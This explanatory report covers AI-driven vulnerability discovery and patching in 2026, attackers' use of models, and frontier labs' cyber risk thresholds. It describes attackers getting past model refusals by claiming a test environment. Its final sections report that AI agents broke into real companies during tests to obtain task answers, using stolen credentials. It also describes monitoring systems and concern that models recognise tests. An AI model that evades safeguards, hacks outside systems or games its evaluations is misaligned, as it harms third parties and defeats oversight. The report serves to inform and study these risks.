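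Most teams combined language models with fuzzing. A model reads the code, works out what kind of input the program takes, and writes a short Python script to generate some. The fuzzer mutates those inputs and records which parts of the program they reach. When it stops reaching new code, the model looks for an input that will. If the model tries to trigger a flaw and fails, its input can still give the fuzzer a useful starting point.

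DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They produced patches for 11 of the 12 in Java but for none of the six in C, according to CyberScoop.

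The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a much lower figure, $152 per task, because it counts each successful crash input, patch, report assessment or set of linked findings as a separate task. A single team would probably pay less than $5,000 per flaw, since the seven often found the same ones.

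After the final, DARPA paid the teams to search real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Google DeepMind's CodeMender also combines language models with program analysis. In its first six months, it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code, according to The Hacker News (2025). In July 2026, Google connected it to OSS-Fuzz. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that CodeMender now receives the details of a crash, looks for the underlying cause and writes a patch. It then confirms that the program compiles, the crash is gone and the existing tests still pass. For now, Google's engineers also review every patch, and the service covers only memory errors in C and C++.

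Tests can't show that a patch has removed a flaw completely. A bad patch might block the one input that caused the crash and let a similar one through. The DARPA contest reduced this risk by testing each patch against the crash inputs from all seven teams. A proof would cover the remaining inputs, but only if someone had specified what the code should do.

### Could cheap proof end whole classes of flaws?

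Companies are now trying to use proofs on a much larger scale. Metz reports that &Truth, a start-up in Palo Alto, wants to take hours or days to verify software that experts would need years to verify.

The case is strongest for memory errors, because nearly every program must follow the same rule, which is to read and write only its own memory. Engineers can prove that a library follows this rule without working out what the library is for. Much of the protection doesn't need a proof, since newer languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors automatically. But Rust lets programmers switch off the protection in sections marked "unsafe", which cause about two thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software, according to Lean's overview. Engineers at Google are building a tool for writing Lean specifications inside such code, so that agents can prove it safe.

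Logic errors are harder to rule out by proof because each program needs its own rules. A proof that strangers can't read users' mail, for example, requires an exact definition of "stranger." Metz adds that even a verified program may behave in ways its designers didn't foresee once real people use it.

The amount of old code is another difficulty. The programs in the DARPA final alone contained 54 million lines. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, proving them correct would take more than a billion lines of proof. At $400 per line of code, the upper estimate for seL4, it would cost about $22 billion. The 180 million lines that Claude wrote suggest that length is no longer the main obstacle. Models can also help update proofs when the code changes, work that the seL4 developer considers significant but manageable. Microsoft's engineers keep Lean proofs of their main cryptographic library up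 to date while they continue to optimise it.

But old code often has flaws that someone must fix before the code can be proved safe, and maintainers already struggle to keep up with reports. Unlike seL4, most old code also wasn't written with proof in mind, so the effort spent on seL4 may be a poor guide to the effort old code would need.

Machine-checked proofs, if they become easy to produce, could plausibly make memory errors rare in important, actively maintained libraries. They will help much less with the customised equipment in hospitals and power stations, because a proof about the new version of a library does not protect a machine that still runs the old one. According to Cybersecurity Dive, operators of this equipment often struggle to test patches, if they can install them at all.

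## Who gains more from flaw-finding models, attackers or defenders?

Developers and criminals can run similar models on the same code. Who gains more depends on how fast defenders find flaws and get repairs onto people's machines, and how fast attackers turn flaws into exploits. In 2026, models made finding and exploiting flaws much faster. Repair sped up mainly at large companies, so small open-source projects and people who run old software have fared worst so far.

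### The race

Defenders have the source code, know what it is supposed to do, and can search it before anyone installs it. If they remove a flaw before release, no attacker can use it. But attackers need only one flaw that works, and they can pick the weakest target. They can also learn about flaws from published fixes instead of searching for them, then attack the many machines still running the old version.

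The answer depends a lot on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Suppose a hypothetical program has 100 flaws, of which the defenders' model finds 60 and the attackers' model finds 40. If the two searches are unrelated, about 24 of the attackers' 40 will also be among the defenders' 60, leaving 16 after the defenders repair everything they found. If both models find the easiest flaws first, all 40 could be among the 60, leaving the attackers with none. Overlap therefore helps defenders once the repairs are in place, but until then it makes delay more dangerous because someone else will probably find the same flaw soon.

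The overlap appears to be large. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, say that other researchers have independently found several of the security bugs that AI tools had already identified. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers will now release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

### The comparison with fuzzers

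Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect defenders to gain more in the long run, after a difficult transition. They base this partly on the history of fuzzers. A developer who fuzzes a program before each release removes most of what the fuzzer can find, so an attacker with the same fuzzer finds little. Models could have the same effect. Anthropic now runs OSS Scanner, a service modelled on Google's OSS-Fuzz that searches open-source projects for flaws at their maintainers' request.

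However, a fuzzer only produces a crash, and a skilled person then has to work out whether and how it can be exploited. Mythos Preview can often do this too, so it gives attackers more than a fuzzer does. Models also report many kinds of flaw that a fuzzer can't detect, and people have to judge each report.

The comparison also assumes that the supply of flaws in a program will eventually run low. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy agrees. He told WIRED that more old bugs will surface but "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. That seems plausible for any one model, but each new model may find flaws that the last one missed, so developers might have to recheck the same code many times.

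Even if Anthropic is right about new code, old code may not become safe. A fuzzer protects users only if someone fixes the flaws it finds and users install the fixes. Both steps have been slow in 2026.

### What happened to the flaws Anthropic found

In April, less than 1% of the potential flaws found by Mythos Preview had been repaired. Anthropic has since published running totals for open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the May counts of reports and patches to a security mailing list, and Anthropic published the number of potential flaws in an update at about the same time. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026), which also includes flaws found by Anthropic's other models.

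| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At the same pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch them all, even if Anthropic reported no more.

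Most candidates haven't reached a maintainer. Anthropic pays six outside firms to check them, and by November the firms had reviewed 6,376, or about a sixth, and judged 94% of those to be real. To avoid the delay, Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an outside check, so some of the unpatched reports may be false alarms.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counts far fewer repairs than Anthropic does. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in November he found 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. He and Anthropic count almost the same number of reported flaws (5,083 and 5,087), but he counts 4% of them as fixed and Anthropic counts 12%. This may be because repairs are slow to appear in the ledger.

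Garrity also doubts the 94%, because the ledger contains 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly explains the discrepancy. The company counts duplicates as valid because the flaws are real, and it also counts flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The 94% is a reasonable measure of how rarely the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, but it overstates how many separate, useful repairs its reports could lead to.

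Companies with many paid engineers have done much better. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. According to Hackaday, Microsoft shipped over 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025.

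But the customers then have to install all these fixes, and large organisations usually test them first. Few organisations could spare as many people as Bank of America, which has assigned 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos and other models found, its chief executive said, according to PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026).

### A maintainer's year

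In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found it strange that developers had patched almost none of the flaws, and he suspected a problem with the data. A more ordinary explanation is that maintainers can't keep up. Techzine reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, announced an October release to fix 22 flaws at once. One was high-severity, only the third such flaw in curl since 2021. The team had refused all vulnerability reports during July so that its members could recover, which Stenberg calls possibly its best decision in a long while.

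Stenberg says invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and the difficulty now is a huge number of accurate ones. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a proposed fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

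So an impressive 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but only five of those were security problems. Many described strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. The maintainers still had to read every report, and Stenberg complains that AI-written ones are always far too long. He is considering leaving the programme if the findings remain so trivial.

The low severity could mean that curl is running out of serious flaws, as one would expect from the comparison with fuzzers. But the high-severity flaw was found only weeks earlier, after many people had searched the code with AI. Stenberg expects no slowdown for at least several months. Writing curl in a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed so far in 2026, so proving its code memory-safe would also have left most of them in place.

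Since 26 October, the number of reports has also forced curl's maintainers to handle flaws of low and medium severity in public, where they hope outsiders will help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers longer to exploit the flaws before a repair is ready. The choice is sensible for an exhausted team, and the risk is limited to minor flaws, but it shows that even accurate reports can make users less safe if they arrive faster than people can deal with them.

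### The PHP flaws

A serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, shows how the race between attackers and defenders can go. If a PHP program runs out of memory, the engine that runs it jumps to its clean-up code, even if it was halfway through building a piece of data. The half-built data stays in memory, and later code treats it as complete. An attacker can make the server run commands by choosing what a request leaves in memory.

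The PHP team had known about the weakness since 2024 but hadn't seen how anyone could exploit it. On 30 July 2026 Calif, a Californian security firm, began examining PHP with OpenAI's models. It reported a flaw on 11 August and sent a working attack three days later, according to OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026). Researchers at OpenAI and at the Google-owned company Wiz also found the flaws with AI, Wiz on 19 August. The three teams found them within three weeks, which is further evidence that different teams' discoveries overlap, although two of the teams were linked because OpenAI had invited Calif into its programme.

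The repair took until 21 October, 71 days after the first report. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the repair required major changes to the engine. The team also had to avoid breaking other people's extensions. It had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

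Attackers needed much less time. The Vanguard USA reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers also recorded early attempts, and that the company couldn't say how the attackers had learned of the flaws. Some details had come out on 20 October, a day before the repair, which may explain the early attempts.

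Attempted attacks often fail, and three days after the announcement the PHP Foundation still knew of no successful one. But Check Point, a security company, later reported attacks from 30 October on in which intruders installed backdoors and destructive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). About 73% of PHP installations were running versions too old to receive official fixes, so their owners can't simply install the patch.

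Ryan Austin, the Calif researcher who found the attack, says he used nothing that others couldn't get, so criminals would probably have found it too. Without Calif's work, they might have had months to use it before anyone noticed. Tom's Hardware objects that the flaws might have stayed harmless if nobody had used AI to make them exploitable, but that would be a good argument only if nobody besides Calif had the necessary tools. Defenders made some good use of their lead, since Cloudflare had protections running about nine hours before the announcement.

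On 19 November the PHP Foundation repaired another 18 flaws, seven of them critical. The security firm Depthfirst had found one of the critical flaws with models tuned for security work. All 18 require unusual settings, so they are less dangerous than the two October flaws. Still, the team was repairing new critical flaws a month after its largest emergency, while many sites had yet to deal with the old ones.

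### How attackers have used models

Attackers have used very few of the flaws that people now find with AI. Hackaday reports that by mid-November the public register of vulnerabilities had gained roughly 95,000 entries in 2026, but only about 200 had been added to the US cybersecurity agency's list of flaws known to be exploited. *VulnCheck's State of Exploitation Report with Patrick Garrity* (Bressers, 2026) summarises a similar result for the first half of the year, when far more flaws were recorded but the number exploited did not grow.

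This is good evidence that not every new flaw leads to an attack. It is weaker evidence about the total damage, because one exploited flaw can affect thousands of organisations and the list includes only attacks that somebody noticed. The half-year figures also stop before October, when the number of attacks seems to have jumped.

Reuters asked 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October, which people in the industry call "Black October". Most reported large increases in breaches, many of them between 30% and 100%, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Sygnia, an Israeli firm, turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first six months of the year.

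LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) reports less dramatic answers from some firms. Rapid7's incidents rose by 41%, but its critical incidents didn't rise, and Sophos and Huntress saw no more cases than a year earlier. Most of these firms sell help against attacks, and their counts don't separate attacks run by AI from the rest. The increase is probably real, but nobody can yet tell how much of it came from models.

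On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that lets language models carry out most stages of a break-in. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI says the tool also lets people with very little skill attack several organisations at once. In South Korea, attackers who used ARTEX stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

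The security firm NorForge found more than 20 control panels for a similar tool, Cairn, exposed on the internet. Reuters identified the victims and contacted them. The farm-equipment maker Deere had taken "remediation actions" but saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the attack had reached only a site with product support information. The evidence for these cases is unusually good, and the damage was small.

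The CyberCartel case became public in October and is based on research by the security start-up Straiker. The hacking group had attacked Latin American businesses since at least 2012. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports that the group used Claude, Grok and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI against more than 400 institutions and stole passwords and customer data. It told the models they were working in a test environment, and if one refused, it tried another. The group already knew how to break in, so the models mainly let it attack more places faster. It doesn't seem to have used Mythos. In November 2025, Anthropic had disclosed an earlier attack carried out with its AI, the espionage campaign GTG-1002.

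Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike takes a similar view of AI attacks in general. He thinks AI has made attacks faster and more persistent but has not created new kinds of attack, as Wilson (2026) reports in *What happened in Black October?*. His view fits the known crimes but understates what models can do when experts use them, since the PHP attack was new and had defeated the people who knew the code best.

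Speed matters more when each attempt is so cheap. Gambit, another security company, studied a thief who used three free agent tools to plant card-stealing code on websites. Origo's *AI-támadás* (2026) reports that the AI cost an average of $25.46 per target examined in detail, ranging from about $3 to $79. Gambit estimated the operation's total AI cost at $12,000 to $18,000. The thief infected at least 119 sites, so the AI cost at most about $150 per infected site. Two companies alone lost the details of over 600,000 valid cards.

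Defenders can also find flaws cheaply. The successful OpenBSD run cost under $50, and DARPA's contest cost about $5,000 per flaw. Those figures are for finding new flaws in well-tested code, which is harder than looking for weak websites. But defenders also have to pay people to check each report, write a repair and install it, while a thief can skip any target where the attack fails.

### How long defenders have

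Restricting access to a laboratory's strongest models works only until someone releases an equally capable model that anyone can download. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI estimated in July that the leading downloadable models were four to seven months behind the strongest models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short security tasks, but it matched only the older Opus 4.5 in The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these longer tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the long attack.

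The open models were also much cheaper. A full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, which might make up for some of the difference in skill.

Safeguards did little to hinder AISI. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again a few times. Anyone with a copy of an open model can also train it not to refuse, and the developer can't monitor how the copy is used or withdraw it.

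If the gap stayed the same, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns against extrapolating this way, because its tests don't show whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Open models may take longer to catch up, particularly on exploits.

Four to seven months is enough time for a company like Mozilla to search its code and fix what it finds. PHP's small team did so in a little over two months. But open-source software as a whole needs much longer. If maintainers keep patching at the rate since May, in four to seven months they would fix about 400 to 700 of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them, which is at most about a sixth of those still unpatched.

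Many attackers are already using existing models instead of waiting for better ones. Investigators examined the copies of ARTEX that attackers were running and found that the most common models were from DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI says attackers chose these models because they were capable, fairly cheap and did not refuse work described as a security test.

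## How do laboratories decide that a model is too capable for ordinary release?

Holding back a powerful model can give defenders a few months' head start, but only if the laboratory recognises the danger before release. The largest laboratories have therefore written down in advance which abilities would concern them and how they would respond if a model had those abilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or limits on release.

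*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of these documents by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, identifies two thresholds that most of them share in some form. A model crosses one if it lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it carries out a whole attack without human help.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

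OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In each category there are two levels, High and Critical. These are the ones for cybersecurity:

| | High | Critical |
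|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target, or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and their exploitation | Find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal |
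| What OpenAI must do | Apply strict security controls, and have safeguards against misuse before outside release and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

A hardened system is one set up to resist attack. OpenAI rates a model High if it could increase an existing danger and Critical if it could create a danger with no precedent. Because a Critical danger would be new, the safeguards must be in place while OpenAI is still developing the model.

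Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a model. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached a capability threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker would try to get around refusals, and it uses the best scaffolds available. It still treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since somebody may later find a better way to use it.

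The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can ask for a deeper study, such as tests by outside experts, and it weighs all the evidence, not only the scores. It then recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A committee of the board oversees the process.

The group can recommend releasing a model that has crossed a threshold, even the Critical one, if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A company can therefore make a dangerous model releasable by improving its safeguards.

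### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's rules

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar structure. It set capability levels and the protections each one required, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk. The system card for Mythos Preview describes the new process. Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed the policy's thresholds. It also publishes regular reports on the risk from all its models, and if it releases one that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must explain how the new model changes the assessment. Staff collect evidence from automated tests,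 trials with people and outside experts, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.

In the system card, Anthropic assessed four dangers under the policy: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with making new ones, harmful actions by the model itself, and automated research that could upset the balance of power. The card covers cyberattacks, which weren't among the four, in a separate section. The Frontier Model Forum's comparison lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, but the comparison was published 11 days before version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

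Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels for misuse, which covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and for automated AI research. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model reaches the cyber level if it can help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include a systematic search for risks, an analysis of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

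In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which come before its critical levels, in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, a model that reaches one of these levels triggers assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk. The new version also requires stronger protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups for models that reach the misuse levels.

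OpenAI defines its Critical level by what a tester can watch a model do, such as writing an exploit for a zero-day, while Google DeepMind defines its cyber level by expected harm, which matters more but is much harder to measure. Both levels rely on judgement. The Frontier Model Forum points out that companies use words like "significant" and "material" without an agreed meaning, so two companies could test the same model and reach different conclusions.

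### Is mathematical ability a risk category?

None of the three frameworks lists mathematical ability as a danger in itself. Anthropic's category for automated research comes closest, because it covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security. A model that quickly found practical attacks on encryption would seem to fit, though Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. The Mythos Preview system card lists the result on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad under general capabilities, alongside tests of coding and chart reading.

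OpenAI has five criteria for tracking an ability. There must be a plausible route from the ability to severe harm, a way to measure the ability, and a realistic scenario in which the harm is severe. The harm must also be impossible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A practical attack on common encryption could meet four of these, including the last, since nobody can take back messages that an attacker has recorded and decrypted. The remaining criterion, measurement, is difficult to meet because a test would have to use unsolved problems, and a model that fails to break a cipher this month may succeed with another approach next month. Deliberately weak schemes like HAWK-256 would allow a partial test.

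A threshold based on mathematics scores in general would also work badly, because most advances in mathematics threaten nobody.

A jump in mathematical ability does not trigger security testing by itself, but it will usually coincide with something that does. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, whatever the model is good at. Its framework also covers minor updates with unexpectedly large gains and internal-only agents that substantially advance what AI can do. The unnamed model behind the 722 mathematics manuscripts probably belongs in the last group, although the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. At Anthropic, a new model must be significantly more capable overall to trigger testing.

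Security testing is most likely to miss a specialised prover, which might make a large advance in mathematics without looking like a general frontier model. Training on mathematics often improves programming, so a laboratory would be wise to test such a system for security skills too.

Anthropic looks directly for attacks on encryption. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*, the company describes its lattice papers as part of its continuing work to evaluate its models. But a theoretical attack of that kind doesn't meet OpenAI's Critical level, which requires working exploits or attacks that the model can carry out.

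### Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. An early version passed, and staff began using it on 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy.

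Further testing showed that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic concluded that general release would help attackers as well as defenders, so on 7 April it announced that only a small group of partners would have access, for defensive work.

Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview. In a footnote to the system card, it states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its overall conclusion under that policy was that catastrophic risks remained low. Mythos Preview is therefore a poor example of a threshold stopping a release.

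Anthropic deserves credit for withholding the model when its policy did not require it to. But because no threshold required the decision, none specified what would make the model safe to release. Anthropic said only that the findings would inform its later releases and their safeguards. Outsiders therefore had no fixed standard for judging those releases, and another company with the same policy could have put the model on general sale.

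### OpenAI's decision on Astra

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun to plan and test as though every new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity risk. GPT-5 scored 27% on one capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

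On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI did not claim that Astra was Critical, but the possibility was enough for it to tighten security. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on further tests.

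The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not completely halt work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still on hold, while others that met the stricter requirements continued.

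This may have complied with the rules, because OpenAI hadn't yet decided that Astra was Critical. However, it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, and on 18 August it still described the update as future work. Soon after the 2025 version came out, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the company for not having worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The criticism proved reasonable, since OpenAI had to settle much of its response after it already had the model.

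On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra had crossed the threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on ExploitBench, but the flaws it tests were public and might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

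The definition of Critical refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described full attacks on only two. It could have argued that two were too few, but it took the more cautious reading and designated Astra as Critical.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate programs that check for misuse provide further protection. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced security features at first.

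OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview*, published the same day, calls Astra the most capable model OpenAI has broadly deployed. The company had promised to publish the details of its safety tests in the system card at launch, so outsiders had no time to examine them before the release.

Faced with a similar danger, Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI sold its model but restricted the model's most dangerous ability. OpenAI's approach lets many more people benefit from the model's other skills, but it depends on safeguards that keep working against people trying to defeat them. In November OpenAI also rated a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that only vetted customers could use it.

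### Models that attacked real companies during tests

Most of these rules assume that the main danger begins when outsiders can use a model. In July 2026 it became clear that a model could do harm while the laboratory was still testing it.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while taking ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test described earlier. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that they were looking for the answers to their task. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible.

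Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. In August Meta reported that its Muse model had attacked another company after a mistake in a test set-up gave the model internet access. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords. Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

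A decision about release could not have prevented any of this. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model at the High level, and the company had monitored what it considered its riskiest work. But it admitted in August that the monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the model that escaped was never monitored. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had been using for customers and concluded that they would have stopped the attack, which suggests that its products were better protected than its experiments.

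OpenAI first responded by stopping its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then examined each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

The new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. Suspicious cases go to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If an alert suggests that a model has broken through an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

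OpenAI also turned the incident into a test. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated network, where they could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the test covers one kind of misbehaviour in one simulation, and OpenAI already knew what it wanted to prevent when it trained Astra. According to The Insider, the company still worries that models may recognise a test and change their behaviour.

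In late September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about unauthorised behaviour, and paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months. It resumed training in October with stronger protections and the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider.

Soon after Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he would extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

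Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Still, the measures address many of the weaknesses seen in the July incidents. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety and security work and building computing systems that better protect its models from theft. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones.

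The pace of improvement was another reason for concern. A few weeks earlier, METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and thought much of the acceleration came from AI.

### Can a laboratory judge its own model?

A company that spends billions of dollars on a model has a financial incentive to judge it safe enough to sell. The company also sets the risk thresholds and can change them. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI once said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. When OpenAI revised its policy in 2025, it said it would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

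OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI didn't invoke this rule when it announced Astra's release. If it did invoke the rule, it would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions, while under pressure to catch up.

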